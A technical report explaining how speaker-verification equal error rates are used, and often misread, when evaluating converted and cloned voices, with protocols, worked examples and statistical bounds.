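# Speaker-verification equal error rate as a test of converted and cloned voices

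## Speaker verification, voice conversion and the equal error rate

Speaker verification is the task of deciding automatically whether two recordings come from the same speaker, and a verifier is a model that does this. Call centres use verifiers to check that callers are who they claim to be. Smartphones and online shops also had them by 2014, when Wu and Li surveyed the field in *Voice conversion versus speaker verification*.

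Voice conversion changes a recording of one person, the source speaker, so that it sounds like another, the target speaker, while the words stay the same. Anyone who builds a conversion system has to show that the output resembles the target, and many researchers do this with a speaker verifier. They use it to score converted recordings and genuine recordings of the target against other genuine speech by the target, then calculate an equal error rate (EER) to measure how well the scores separate the two groups. An EER of 0% means the scores separate real from converted speech perfectly, and 50% means they do no better than chance.

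Engineers built speaker verifiers to tell real people apart, so testing converted or cloned voices with them is a second use. The usefulness of the result depends on how the verifiers and conversion systems work.

### How a verifier compares two recordings

A verifier compares a test recording with an enrolment recording, which is genuine speech that the target speaker supplied earlier. Some verifiers require a fixed phrase, but those relevant here accept any words, so the two recordings may differ in length and have no sentence in common. The verifier therefore reduces each recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers computed so that embeddings of the same speaker's recordings lie close together.

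Rouvier and Bousquet (2026), who present *Kiwano*, an open-source toolkit for building verifiers, describe the usual way to turn a recording into a vector. Software cuts the audio into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and typically measures the energy in 80 frequency bands in each window. A neural network processes this sequence, and a pooling layer condenses the network's output into a single vector, which has 256 numbers in their experiments, however long the recording was. The network is trained to classify recordings by speaker, using about a million recordings of 5,994 people. The training objective draws vectors from the same speaker together and pushes those from different speakers apart. The resulting vectors also work for people outside the training set.

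The score for a pair of recordings is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$\text{score}(e_1,e_2)=\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two embeddings, so a score near 1 means that they point almost the same way. An older scoring method, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), models how embeddings vary between speakers and between recordings of one speaker. It then computes how much more likely the pair of embeddings is if one person spoke both recordings than if two people did.

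According to *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), commercial systems add PLDA, score normalisation and calibration to the bare cosine score so that one threshold holds across recording conditions.

### The threshold and the two errors

A score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold. In the notation of Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, the verifier accepts the pair as one speaker if the score $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise rejects it. It can go wrong in two ways. A false rejection, or miss, turns away the right person. A false acceptance, or false alarm, lets in the wrong one. Both rates depend on where the threshold sits:

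$$P_{\text{miss}}(\tau)=P(s\le\tau\mid\text{same speaker})$$

$$P_{\text{fa}}(\tau)=P(s>\tau\mid\text{different speakers})$$

The EER is the value the two rates share at the threshold $\tau^*$ where they meet:

$$\text{EER}=P_{\text{miss}}(\tau^*)=P_{\text{fa}}(\tau^*)$$

The EER can be seen on a plot with the score on the horizontal axis and the frequency of each score on the vertical axis. Pairs from different speakers form a hump on the left, pairs from the same speaker form a hump on the right, and the two overlap in the middle. A vertical line marks the threshold. The part of the right-hand hump to the left of the line is the false rejections, and the part of the left-hand hump to the right of the line is the false acceptances. Moving the line to the right reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. The EER is the fraction of each hump on the wrong side of the line when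 the two fractions are equal.

If both score distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, the EER depends only on the distance $d$ between their peaks, measured in standard deviations: $\text{EER}=\Phi(-d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Peaks four standard deviations apart give an EER of 2.3%. At two standard deviations it is 16%, at one it is 31%, and when the peaks coincide it is 50%. Real scores are less regular, but the formula is a useful guide to the scale. An EER of 31%, which may sound close to chance, can describe two groups whose typical scores differ by a whole standard deviation.

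On a finite set of recordings, the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates change in steps and may never be exactly equal. The usual solution is to use the score threshold at which they differ least. *Enkidu* (2025) describes this method in its study of protection against voice cloning.

In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) checked the EER on genuine speech from 42 speakers, using seven verifiers. When they compared each speaker with the others, the average EER was between 0% and 5%, depending on the verifier. They then split each speaker's recordings at random into two groups and treated one group as if it were synthetic. The EER was 50% or 51%, as expected when the two groups don't differ.

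The EER is appealing partly because it needs no threshold chosen in advance and, as Kinnunen and colleagues point out, does not depend on how many pairs of each kind the test contains. However, its threshold comes from the same scores that are being tested. A bank, by contrast, has to fix a threshold before it takes a call, and it may well fear a false acceptance more than a false rejection, whereas the EER treats the two alike.

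Verifiers now make very few errors at their original job, at least on familiar material. On VoxCeleb1-O, a standard benchmark of 37,611 pairs, Rouvier and Bousquet reach an EER of 0.34%. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, reach 0.35% from four-second extracts. The EER depends on the test set as well as the verifier. Before final tuning, the four models that Rouvier and Bousquet compared had EERs of 0.50% to 0.66% on VoxCeleb1-O, but 10.3% to 14.7% on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese speech unlike their training data. Poor sound quality also raises the EER. When Borodin and colleagues degraded the benchmark's recordings in 26 ways, including noise, filtering and telephone compression, the EER of the public model they started from rose from 1.6% to 7.2%. Their retrained version had an EER of 2.0% on the degraded recordings.

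### Timbre, and the rest of a voice

Two people can say the same sentence at the same pitch and still sound different because their voices differ in timbre. Timbre depends mostly on the size and shape of the vocal tract, and it appears in a recording as a characteristic spread of energy across frequencies. The body also sets a person's pitch range. Rhythm, accent and intonation are largely habits learned from a region, a language or a social circle. Speech researchers group rhythm, intonation and loudness as prosody.

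Most verifiers rely on the spectrum, and so on timbre. Wu and Li observe that professional mimics copy prosody, accent, pronunciation and choice of words more than the spectral cues that automatic systems use. Carbonneau and colleagues tested what modern embeddings retain by trying to predict measurable features of a voice from the embedding alone. The predictions worked well for average pitch and several measures of voice quality, but poorly for speaking rate, the length of voiced sounds and how much the pitch varies. A high cosine score is therefore good evidence of similar timbre and average pitch, but little evidence of a similar way of talking.

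### How voice conversion works

Most current systems work in three steps, which *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025) describes for several of them. The system first extracts the content of the source recording, meaning the sequence of speech sounds with as little of the speaker's voice as possible. It then replaces the source speaker's characteristics with the target's. Finally, a neural network generates a new waveform from the content and the target's characteristics. If the network works from an intermediate acoustic representation, it is called a vocoder.

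The open system SeedVC, for example, takes content features from Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and the target speaker's characteristics from CAM++, a speaker-verification network. A generative model then combines them. SeedVC therefore represents the target's voice with the same kind of model that researchers later use to judge the result.

The first step is difficult because speech features tend to carry information about the speaker as well as the words. Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, trained the same kind of generator on many content representations. With some, the generator nearly reconstructed the original recording, including the voice. Others removed the speaker information, but supervised representations did so only when their capacity was small enough. Designers therefore limit the capacity of the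 content representation. The system in *TVTSyn* (2026), for instance, passes the content through a limited set of discrete codes to remove the remaining speaker information. Conversion suffers when too much of that information remains. In the tests in *Kanade* (2026), the speech codecs FACodec and TiCodec kept most of the speaker information in their content codes and transferred the target's timbre poorly.

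A good conversion, by the standard in *Kanade*, has the timbre of the target and the speech sounds and prosody of the source. The output may well combine the target's voice with the source's rhythm. Given what embeddings leave out, a verifier could easily fail to detect this, though a close friend of the target might notice.

Voice conversion systems now need much less speech from the target speaker than they once did. *The Voice Conversion Challenge 2018* (2018) gave each team 81 sentences from every speaker, and in the main task the source and target speakers had read the same sentences. *Universal Speech Content Factorization* (Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) needs a few seconds of any speech from the target speaker.

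Text-to-speech cloning also produces speech in a target's voice, but it starts from written text and a sample of that voice, and the system has to generate the timing and intonation itself. There is no source speaker whose traits can leak into the output. Voice conversion and text-to-speech cloning share much of their underlying technology, and Li Xinyuan and colleagues use the same features for both. Voice cloning is a general term for synthesis in a particular person's voice by either technique.

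### Three questions about one recording

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. He then received a phone call from scammers who used AI to replicate a senior lawyer's voice, and he ordered the transfers. The scammers took €95 million, of which roughly €53 million was later recovered. Reuters reported this in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), relying on two unnamed sources; both banks declined to comment.

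That fraud needed one listener to believe a voice on the phone, and no verifier was involved. Arshad (2026) interviewed the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun for *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. Hyun finds that people lower their guard when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know.

Call centres that authenticate customers by voice face a different problem, because the cloned voice has to get past a model. Kinnunen and colleagues note that callers use their own phones, so an attacker can insert voice-changing software between the microphone and the call centre. An operator can guard against this by adding an anti-spoofing detector, a model trained to tell genuine speech from synthetic, converted or replayed speech, regardless of who is speaking. A verifier compares two recordings to determine whether they match, while a detector usually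 examines only the test recording.

A converted recording raises three separate questions: whether a verifier accepts it as the target speaker, whether a listener does, and whether it can be detected as synthetic. The answers can differ. For example, a recording might have the target's timbre but also a faint buzz from the vocoder, so a verifier could accept it while a detector flags it. The 2018 challenge also separated these judgements in its listening tests. Listeners rated naturalness on one scale and used another to judge whether two samples could come from the same speaker, with instructions to ignore any distortion.

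Researchers use the EER for two of the three questions and also to measure how good the verifier itself is, which blurs these distinctions.

| Label | The two groups of scores | Which direction is good, and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity EER | A verifier's scores for genuine and for converted speech of one target | Higher, towards 50%, for the builder of the conversion system |
| Verification EER | A verifier's scores for same-speaker and for different-speaker pairs, all genuine | Lower, for the builder of the verifier |
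| Detection EER | A detector's scores for genuine and for synthetic speech | Lower, for the builder of the detector; higher, for an attacker |

The three labels are shorthand coined for this report. The literature calls all of them "EER", and the reader has to work out from context whether a higher or lower figure is better. In *LinearVC* (2025), a study of a simple conversion method, the EER measures "objective speaker similarity", and a rise is an improvement. When the researchers gave their content representation more capacity, the EER rose and then fell, and they suspect it fell because traces of the source speaker had begun to leak through. For Borodin and colleagues, who build verifiers, a fall in EER is an improvement.

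## How the test is run on converted speech

*Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors* (Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2023) gives one of the clearest accounts of the test, and later papers have reused its set-up, sometimes down to the number of recordings. The paper introduces kNN-VC, an unusually simple conversion system. It divides the source recording into 20-millisecond frames and uses WavLM, a large speech model, to represent each frame as a vector. It then replaces each vector with the average of the four most similar vectors from the target speaker's recordings, and a vocoder turns the new sequence into sound. Because the output comes entirely from frames of the target's own speech, the timbre should carry over well.

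### The 2023 protocol, step by step

1. The researchers drew 200 recordings from the test portion of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, taking five from each of its 40 speakers.
2. They converted every recording to the voices of the other 39 speakers, which gave 7,800 outputs for each system.
3. They paired each output with an enrolment recording of its target speaker. The score was the cosine between the two recordings' x-vectors, an older type of speaker embedding.
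4. They made an equal number of genuine pairs, each consisting of two different recordings of one target speaker, and scored them in the same way.
5. They labelled the genuine pairs 1 and the pairs with a converted recording 0, then calculated the EER over all the scores together.

In ordinary speaker verification, a pair of recordings is labelled 1 for "same speaker" and 0 for "different speakers". Here both recordings in every pair are meant to be in the target's voice, and 0 means that one of them is a conversion. The test uses no genuine speech from anyone else, including the source speaker. A low EER therefore shows that conversions match the target less well than the target's own recordings do, but it doesn't show why. The output might still resemble the source speaker, or nobody in particular.

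Pooling the scores of all 40 targets under one threshold can raise the EER. Suppose genuine pairs score close to .90 for one target and close to .70 for another, and conversions score .20 lower for each. With a separate threshold for each target, the EER is 0%. When the scores are pooled, conversions of the first target score about .70, the same as genuine pairs for the second, and the EER is 25%.

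Baas and colleagues compared kNN-VC with three earlier systems, giving each about eight minutes of speech per target. They also ran a listening test modelled on the Voice Conversion Challenge 2020, in which people rated from 1 to 4 how similar the speakers in two recordings sounded.

| System | Similarity EER | Listeners' similarity rating |
|---|---|---|
| VQMIVC | 2.22% | 2.09 |
| FreeVC | 8.97% | 2.38 |
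| YourTTS | 25.32% | 2.57 |
| kNN-VC | 37.15% | 2.91 |
| Genuine recordings of the target | not given | 3.19 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use FreeVC and kNN-VC as baselines.

### More enrolment recordings, other verifiers

Two years earlier, several of the same researchers had used more enrolment recordings. In *A Comparison of Discrete and Soft Speech Units for Improved Voice Conversion* (2021), van Niekerk, Carbonneau and colleagues converted many speakers to a single target and paired each output with 50 of the target's recordings instead of one. This makes the result depend less on which recordings are chosen, since a single poor enrolment recording can lower the score of a good conversion. However, the 50 scores for one output are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent scores would.

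"A Comparison of Discrete and Soft Speech Units for Improved Voice Conversion" kept the target speaker and the type of generator fixed and varied only the content representation, so differences in EER can be traced to the representation. Raw features from HuBERT, a speech model similar to WavLM, gave a similarity EER of 27.8%. Discrete units, which assign each frame to one of 100 clusters, raised it to 49.8%. The paper's proposed soft units, which predict a probability for each cluster, reached 45.6%. With another speech model, CPC, the EER was 5.2% for raw features, 41.3% for soft units and 50.0% for discrete units. Raw features gave lower EERs because they carry a lot of information about the source speaker.

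The system with the highest EER was not the best one, though. A speech recogniser got 5.4% of the words wrong with HuBERT's discrete units and 2.6% with its soft units, and listeners found the soft version more natural. But the EER for soft units fell further when the source speech was in another language. With French sources it was 33.9%, against 49.6% for discrete units, and the researchers suspected that soft units kept more of the source speaker's accent.

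*SSL-GMMVC* (Tanabu, Nishijima and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller test of 100 converted–real pairs and 100 real–real pairs, with different sentences in the two recordings of a pair. The verifier compares embeddings from ECAPA-TDNN, a newer network than the one behind x-vectors. The test sentences last two to three seconds and come from six American speakers, converted to one another in all 30 possible combinations. The paper's conversion system fits a set of linear transformations between the WavLM features of two speakers. Its best similarity EER was 27.35%, after training on 300 sentences, compared with 2.85% for FreeVC.

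### What current systems reach

Equal error rates in recent papers range from under 1% to slightly over 50%, and much of this variation has little to do with the quality of the systems.

The highest figures for speech come from the kNN-VC recipe on LibriSpeech. *LinearVC* repeated the 7,800 conversions and obtained 30.2% for SoundStorm, a large generative speech model, 33.6% for its own linear method and 38.9% for kNN-VC. *kNN-SVC* (Shao, Baas and colleagues, 2025) adapted kNN-VC to singing and reached 43.79% on speech and 51.39% on singing. The EER exceeds 50%, which papers often give as the maximum, whenever conversions tend to score higher than the genuine recordings.

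Mandel and Chazan (2026), in *From A to B to A*, report much lower figures. They used ReDimNet, a recent verifier, and gave each system between 3 and 60 seconds of the target's speech. Their own system had the best result, 18.0%. Seed-VC ranged from 0.7% to 9.0%, and Vevo, another recent system with a very large training set, from 1.0% to 13.3%. Each figure comes from 150 conversions, so 0.7% amounts to about one recording. They don't explain how they built the pairs, so their figures can only be compared roughly with those in other papers.

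The choice of target speakers matters as well. Baas and Kamper (2023), in *Voice Conversion for Stuttered Speech, Instruments, Unseen Languages and Textually Described Voices*, ran the test with podcast clips of people who stutter as the targets, and again with 24 speakers of eight European languages. Putting the results for FreeVC and kNN-VC side by side shows how far one system's figure can move:

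| Study | Test conditions | FreeVC | kNN-VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baas and colleagues | LibriSpeech, about 8 minutes per target, x-vectors | 9.0% | 37.2% |
| *LinearVC* | LibriSpeech, 2.7 minutes per target for kNN-VC | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| Baas and Kamper | Targets who stutter, short podcast clips | 25.6% | 46.7% |
| Baas and Kamper | Eight European languages | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Tanabu and colleagues | Short sentences, ECAPA-TDNN | 2.9% | – |
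| Mandel and Chazan | 3 to 60 seconds per target, ReDimNet | – | 3.3–7.3% |

FreeVC's developers trained it on fluent English, so it is unlikely to imitate stuttering podcast speakers better than audiobook readers. Its better score on the podcast speakers more likely arises because short podcast clips of one person match each other less well than audiobook recordings do, which lowers the standard that a conversion has to meet. The drop for kNN-VC under ReDimNet is probably due partly to the stronger verifier and partly to the shorter target recordings, since Baas and colleagues found that kNN-VC gets worse as target speech gets shorter, especially below 30 seconds. A similarity EER is therefore best compared with those of other systems in the same table.

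### A worked example

Ten genuine pairs and ten pairs with a converted recording are enough to see how the calculation works. The scores are invented.

- Real–real: .82, .78, .74, .71, .69, .66, .63, .60, .55, .48
- Converted–real: .72, .68, .64, .61, .58, .54, .50, .46, .41, .35

Four possible thresholds give these errors:

| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | Converted pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
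| .40 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| .52 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| .62 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| .70 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are equal at a threshold of .62, giving a similarity EER of 30%. The average scores, .67 and .55, are about one standard deviation apart, and the formula for normal distributions also gives an EER of roughly 30% at that separation.

Suppose a bank sets the same verifier's threshold at .40 because two recordings of genuine speech rarely score above .40 when they come from different people and rarely score below it when they come from the same person. The verifier accepts nine of the ten conversions.

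Both results are correct. The .62 threshold separates genuine recordings of the target from imitations, while the .40 threshold separates the target from other people. A conversion can score clearly below the target's own recordings and still be far closer to the target than any stranger's voice would be. No bank would use the .62 threshold, because it would reject three in ten genuine callers.

*Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) describes a way to find the settings that make an existing text-to-speech system imitate a given speaker. The study's verifier had a verification EER of 1.0% at a threshold of .410. At that threshold, it accepted 51.7% of the imitations, compared with 1.4% of the stock voices they started from.

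### Acceptance rate and average similarity

The bank's nine out of ten in the example is an acceptance rate, which some researchers report instead of an EER. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Are We from Robust Voice Conversion*, call it the speaker verification accept rate (SVAR). They used the open-source verifier Resemblyzer to score more than 100,000 pairs of genuine recordings, half from the same speaker and half from different speakers. The EER was 5.65%, at a threshold of .6597, and they counted a conversion as successful if it scored above that threshold against the target's recording. *FragmentVC* (2020) uses the name "SV accuracy" for this measure, and security researchers call it the "bypass rate", for instance in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026).

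An acceptance rate is easy to interpret and shows failures clearly. In *Toward Degradation-Robust Voice Conversion*, Huang, Chang and Lee (2021) tested two systems on 250 conversions each. With clean input, the verifier accepted 85.2% of one system's outputs and 86.8% of the other's. With noise, reverberation and filtering added to the input, those rates fell to 5.2% and 4.4%.

The acceptance rate depends heavily on the threshold. In the text-to-speech study, relaxing the threshold until the verifier wrongly accepted 5% of genuine impostors raised the acceptance rate from 51.7% to 89.1%. The measure also cannot rank systems once nearly all of their outputs pass, because a conversion that barely passes counts the same as one that matches the target perfectly.

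The simplest alternative is the average cosine similarity between converted recordings and genuine recordings of the target. It needs neither a threshold nor genuine pairs, but the number means little by itself, because every verifier has its own scale. These are averages for kNN-VC in four papers:

- .97 with x-vectors, in *Training-Free Voice Conversion with Factorized Optimal Transport* (2025)
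- .73 with Resemblyzer, in *Understanding Hyperspherical Geometry of ECAPA-TDNN Embedding* (2026)
- .38 to .63 with ReDimNet, in Mandel and Chazan's tests
- .48 with a verifier that combines WavLM and ECAPA-TDNN, in Selitskiy and Millard (2026), *One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space*

The test recordings differ too, but .97 and .48 can hardly represent the same degree of resemblance. Averages can also be close together. In *GenVC* (2025), three systems score .885, .881 and .878, and those averages don't show whether a listener or a verifier would notice the difference.

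The EER avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squeezing every score in the worked example into the range from .90 to .99 would leave the EER at 30%, provided the order stayed the same. The genuine pairs also provide a baseline for comparison, which an average alone lacks. In *MuteSwap*, Liu, Fang and Lin (2025) give another reason for using the EER, which is that it reflects the whole distribution of scores and an average does not. The EER still depends on the verifier, since a different verifier can put the recordings in a different order.

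An average can still be informative if the researchers supply context. Selitskiy and Millard note that two genuine recordings of one speaker score about .7 with their verifier, so kNN-VC's .48 and FreeVC's .28 fall well short. They also measured similarity to the source speaker, which the similarity EER does not measure. Outputs of kNN-VC scored .18 against the source. Outputs of their own one-step system scored .55 against the source and only .30 against the target, so by this verifier's measure they were still closer to the source speaker.

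### When a low figure is good

Some researchers use the EER in the opposite direction to evaluate cloned voices. They score each synthetic recording against its target and against other speakers, and count a match with the target as correct. The EER is low when the synthetic speech is closer to its target than to other speakers.

In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran this test at Google on a system that clones a voice from a few seconds of speech. They paired each output with every enrolled speaker, and a low EER meant that the verifier could pick out the right speaker. *SelfVC* (2023), a voice-conversion study, reports the figure as "SV-EER", with a downward arrow to show that lower is better. The SV-EER fell as the system received more speech from the target, with little gain beyond 16 seconds.

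In the worked example, suppose that all ten conversions score below .35 against every speaker other than their target. Their scores against the target run from .35 to .72, so a threshold just under .35 separates the two groups perfectly, and the EER under the opposite convention is 0%, the best possible result. The similarity EER for the same conversions is 30%, short of its ideal of 50%. The opposite convention sets an easier task, and a system can do very well at it even when a verifier can still distinguish its output from the real person's speech.

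Liu and colleagues use a variant without any genuine recordings. Their system, MuteSwap, generates speech from a silent video of one person's lips and a photograph of another person's face. A positive pair consists of two outputs made from different images of the same target, and a negative pair consists of two outputs for different targets. MuteSwap's EER was 4.63%, while two systems that start from audio scored 22.37% and 42.00%. In this variant, the EER is low when voices are consistent for each target and distinct between targets, even if every voice is wrong for its target. The researchers therefore needed a separate listening test, in which people judged whether the voice suited the face.

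Another design, used in *Disentangled Speech Representation Learning Based on Factorized Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder* (2022), has two experiments. The first treats the source as the true speaker of the converted recording and leaves the target out of the comparison, while the second treats the target as the true speaker and leaves the source out. A good conversion gives a high EER in the first experiment and a low one in the second. The final measure is the difference between the two EERs, scaled by the verifier's EER on genuine speech.

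Researchers who use voice conversion to protect people's privacy want a high EER because it indicates that the original speakers are hard to recognise. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations Preserve Speech Characteristics while Anonymizing Voices* (2022) tests whether a verifier can still tell, after conversion, if two recordings come from the same speaker. The highest EERs on two collections of speech were 41.18% and 42.19%. These are similar to kNN-VC's figures, but they are not evidence that the output resembles its target.

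### How to tell which convention a table follows

The surest way to tell which convention a reported EER follows is to check which pairs the researchers labelled as negative, usually in the paragraph on evaluation metrics. If the negative pairs contain speech converted to the target's voice and the positive pairs contain genuine recordings of the target, the figure is a similarity EER. If the negative pairs contain other speakers, it follows the opposite convention.

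| Source | Positive pairs | Negative pairs | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baas and colleagues | Two genuine recordings of the target | Conversion and genuine recording of the target | High |
| Jia and colleagues | Synthetic recording and its target | Synthetic recording and another speaker | Low |
| Liu and colleagues | Two outputs for one target | Outputs for two different targets | Low |

An arrow beside "EER" in the column heading is a quicker clue, but it shows only which direction the researchers hoped for. Engineers who defend verifiers against cloned voices compute almost the same quantity as the similarity EER, but they want it to be low. *Tackling Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification with Multi-Model Fusion* (2022) describes a competition that used three EERs, all with genuine recordings of the target as the positive pairs. Its SPF-EER uses imitations of the target as negative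 pairs, as in the kNN-VC test, and a lower figure is better. Its SV-EER uses genuine speech by other people as negative pairs, so it is a verification EER and a different measure from the "SV-EER" in *SelfVC*. Jia and colleagues were building a cloning system, but they also welcomed a low figure when they tested real against synthetic speech of the same speakers. They obtained 2.86% and took it as reassurance that impostors could not easily misuse the system.

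The row for genuine speech can also help identify which convention a paper uses. Under the opposite convention, genuine recordings can have a low EER, which shows the best result to expect. In a similarity test they would score about 50% by construction, and researchers usually print a dash. But a dash alone proves little, since Liu and colleagues also print one under the opposite convention.

*InterBias-SV* (2026) has a table of EERs averaged over 12 verifiers, with 22.5% for FreeVC, 35.7% for kNN-VC and 24.1% for a baseline of genuine speech. The baseline is too far below 50% to be a similarity EER, so it is presumably a verification EER, and a poor one. The other two rows are probably similarity EERs, because they are labelled "spoof vs genuine" and kNN-VC scores higher than FreeVC, as it does in every similarity test that includes both. If so, FreeVC's apparent advantage of 1.6 points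 over genuine speech comes only from printing two different measures in one column.

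## What an equal error rate near 50% can prove

At an EER of exactly 50%, half of the genuine pairs score below the threshold and half of the converted pairs score above it. This proves only that the two sets of pairs have the same median score.

If a bank verifies callers by voice, an EER of 50% means that any threshold admitting most genuine callers also admits at least half of the conversions, because it lies below the median genuine score. Researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, that the conversions are indistinguishable from genuine recordings. Carbonneau and colleagues give the reasoning behind the measure: if synthetic recordings are indistinguishable from genuine ones, no threshold can separate them, and the EER is 50%. That is correct, but the converse doesn't follow, because recordings that are easy to tell apart can also produce an EER of 50%.

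### The lowest error any test can reach

Let $P$ be the distribution of genuine pairs and $Q$ the distribution of pairs that contain a conversion. Any test, whether a verifier with a threshold or a trained phonetician, accepts some pairs as genuine and rejects the rest. If $A$ is the set of pairs it accepts, its false-rejection rate is $1-P(A)$ and its false-acceptance rate is $Q(A)$. The average of the two is

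$$\frac{(1-P(A))+Q(A)}{2}=\frac{1-(P(A)-Q(A))}{2}$$

A test therefore does well to the extent that $P$ and $Q$ disagree about the set it accepts. The largest disagreement over all possible sets is the total variation distance, which the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) define as

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. No test for telling the two apart can therefore have an average error below $(1-\text{TV})/2$. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) uses this bound as a "standard fact", and *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on catching classifiers' mistakes, proves that the best rule reaches it.

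A verifier with its threshold at the EER point is one such test. Both of its error rates equal the EER, so their average does too, and

$$\text{EER}\ge\frac{1-\text{TV}}{2},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\text{TV}\ge 1-2\,\text{EER}$$

FreeVC's equal error rate of 8.97% in the 2023 kNN-VC paper implies a total variation distance of at least .82 between its conversions and genuine speech. Sampling error aside, this proves that the two differ greatly, though the difference could lie in background noise or recording length as well as in the voice. The 37.15% for kNN-VC implies a distance of at least .26. At 50%, the lower bound is 0, which holds for any two sets of recordings.

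A high EER can hide a difference in two ways. The verifier may discard it when it reduces the audio to a score, or the score may preserve it in a form that one threshold can't pick up. In symbols,

$$\frac{1-\text{TV}_{\text{audio}}}{2}\;\le\;\frac{1-\text{TV}_{\text{score}}}{2}\;\le\;\text{EER}$$

Verifiers in general lose information when they turn audio into a score. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) point out in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* that a score may not contain all the relevant information that a more elaborate model could extract from the same two recordings.

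In voice anonymisation, the EER can depend heavily on the choice of enrolment recordings. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports how well a verifier recognised speakers after software had disguised their voices. When the enrolment recordings were the speakers' ordinary speech, the EER was 47% to 58%, which on its own suggested complete anonymity. When the researchers disguised the enrolment recordings as well, it fell to between 26% and 37%. The disguised test recordings still carried information about their speakers that the first comparison had not detected.

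The EER is also an upper limit on the error rate of a user who has calibrated scores, knows what proportion $\pi$ of pairs are genuine, and makes the best decisions. Scores are calibrated when each one correctly gives how much likelier the two recordings are if the pair is genuine than if it is not. According to *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021), this user's error rate is at most the smallest of $\pi$, $1-\pi$ and the EER. The EER is thus the error rate for the least favourable mixture of pairs. For this reason, *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) warns that the EER can exaggerate how well anonymisation protects people. It can likewise exaggerate how hard a converted voice is to tell from the real one.

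### When the scores follow normal distributions

For two normal distributions with equal spread, the EER threshold lies halfway between the peaks, so each error rate is the tail beyond $d/2$ standard deviations. This gives the earlier formula, $\text{EER}=\Phi(-d/2)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is $1-2\,\text{EER}$.

| Distance between mean scores, in standard deviations | EER | Total variation distance of the scores |
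|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| .25 | 45% | .10 |
| .5 | 40% | .20 |
| 1 | 31% | .38 |
| 2 | 16% | .68 |
| 3 | 7% | .87 |

The formula can also convert a published equal error rate into a gap between mean scores. FreeVC's 8.97% corresponds to a gap of 2.7 standard deviations, and kNN-VC's 37.15% to about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

In this case the EER makes full use of the score, because a higher score always means the pair is more likely to be genuine. Brümmer and colleagues need this assumption for a threshold on raw scores to give optimal decisions.

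The formula is misleading when the two score distributions have different spreads. Suppose both are normal with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 1 for converted scores and 3 for genuine ones. The EER is 50%, yet a rule that flags every score within about 1.6 of the mean catches 88% of the conversions and wrongly flags 40% of the genuine pairs, an average error of 26%.

Only data can show how often real scores are normal. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer examined 25 sets of telephone trials from evaluations run by NIST, the American standards institute. The slope of the standard plot of error rates, which is −1 when the two spreads are equal, averaged −.99. They also noticed that PLDA scores tended to look more normal than scores from older methods, including one based on cosine distance. But all of these trials used genuine speech. Conversions come from one piece of software, so there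 is little reason to expect their scores to vary the way scores from a person's recordings do.

### A 50% EER with almost no overlap

An extreme example, again with invented scores, shows the problem. Scores for genuine pairs are spread evenly from .40 to .90, and scores for converted pairs are spread evenly from .64 to .66.

With the threshold at .65, the verifier rejects half of the genuine pairs and accepts half of the converted ones, so the similarity EER is 50%. But a two-sided rule that calls a pair converted if it scores between .64 and .66, and genuine otherwise, catches every conversion. It misjudges only the genuine pairs in that band, which covers .02 of a range of .50, or 4%. Its average error is 2%, the lowest possible, because the total variation distance between the two sets of scores is .96. The usual reading of a 50% EER, that the conversion system is perfect, is therefore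 wrong here.

Even a single threshold can give an average error below 50% here if it is set away from the equal-error point. A threshold of .66 rejects all the conversions and 52% of the genuine pairs, for an average error of 26%.

A conversion system could produce such scores by giving every sentence the same, typical version of the target's voice. Real people sound different when they are tired, have a cold or move away from the microphone, so their scores vary more.

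*Anonymizing Speech* (2023) describes a similar case, a simulation in which same-speaker scores lie between two clusters of different-speaker scores. The EER is 50%, but it falls to 15% after a recalibration that treats the middle scores as the strongest evidence for "same speaker".

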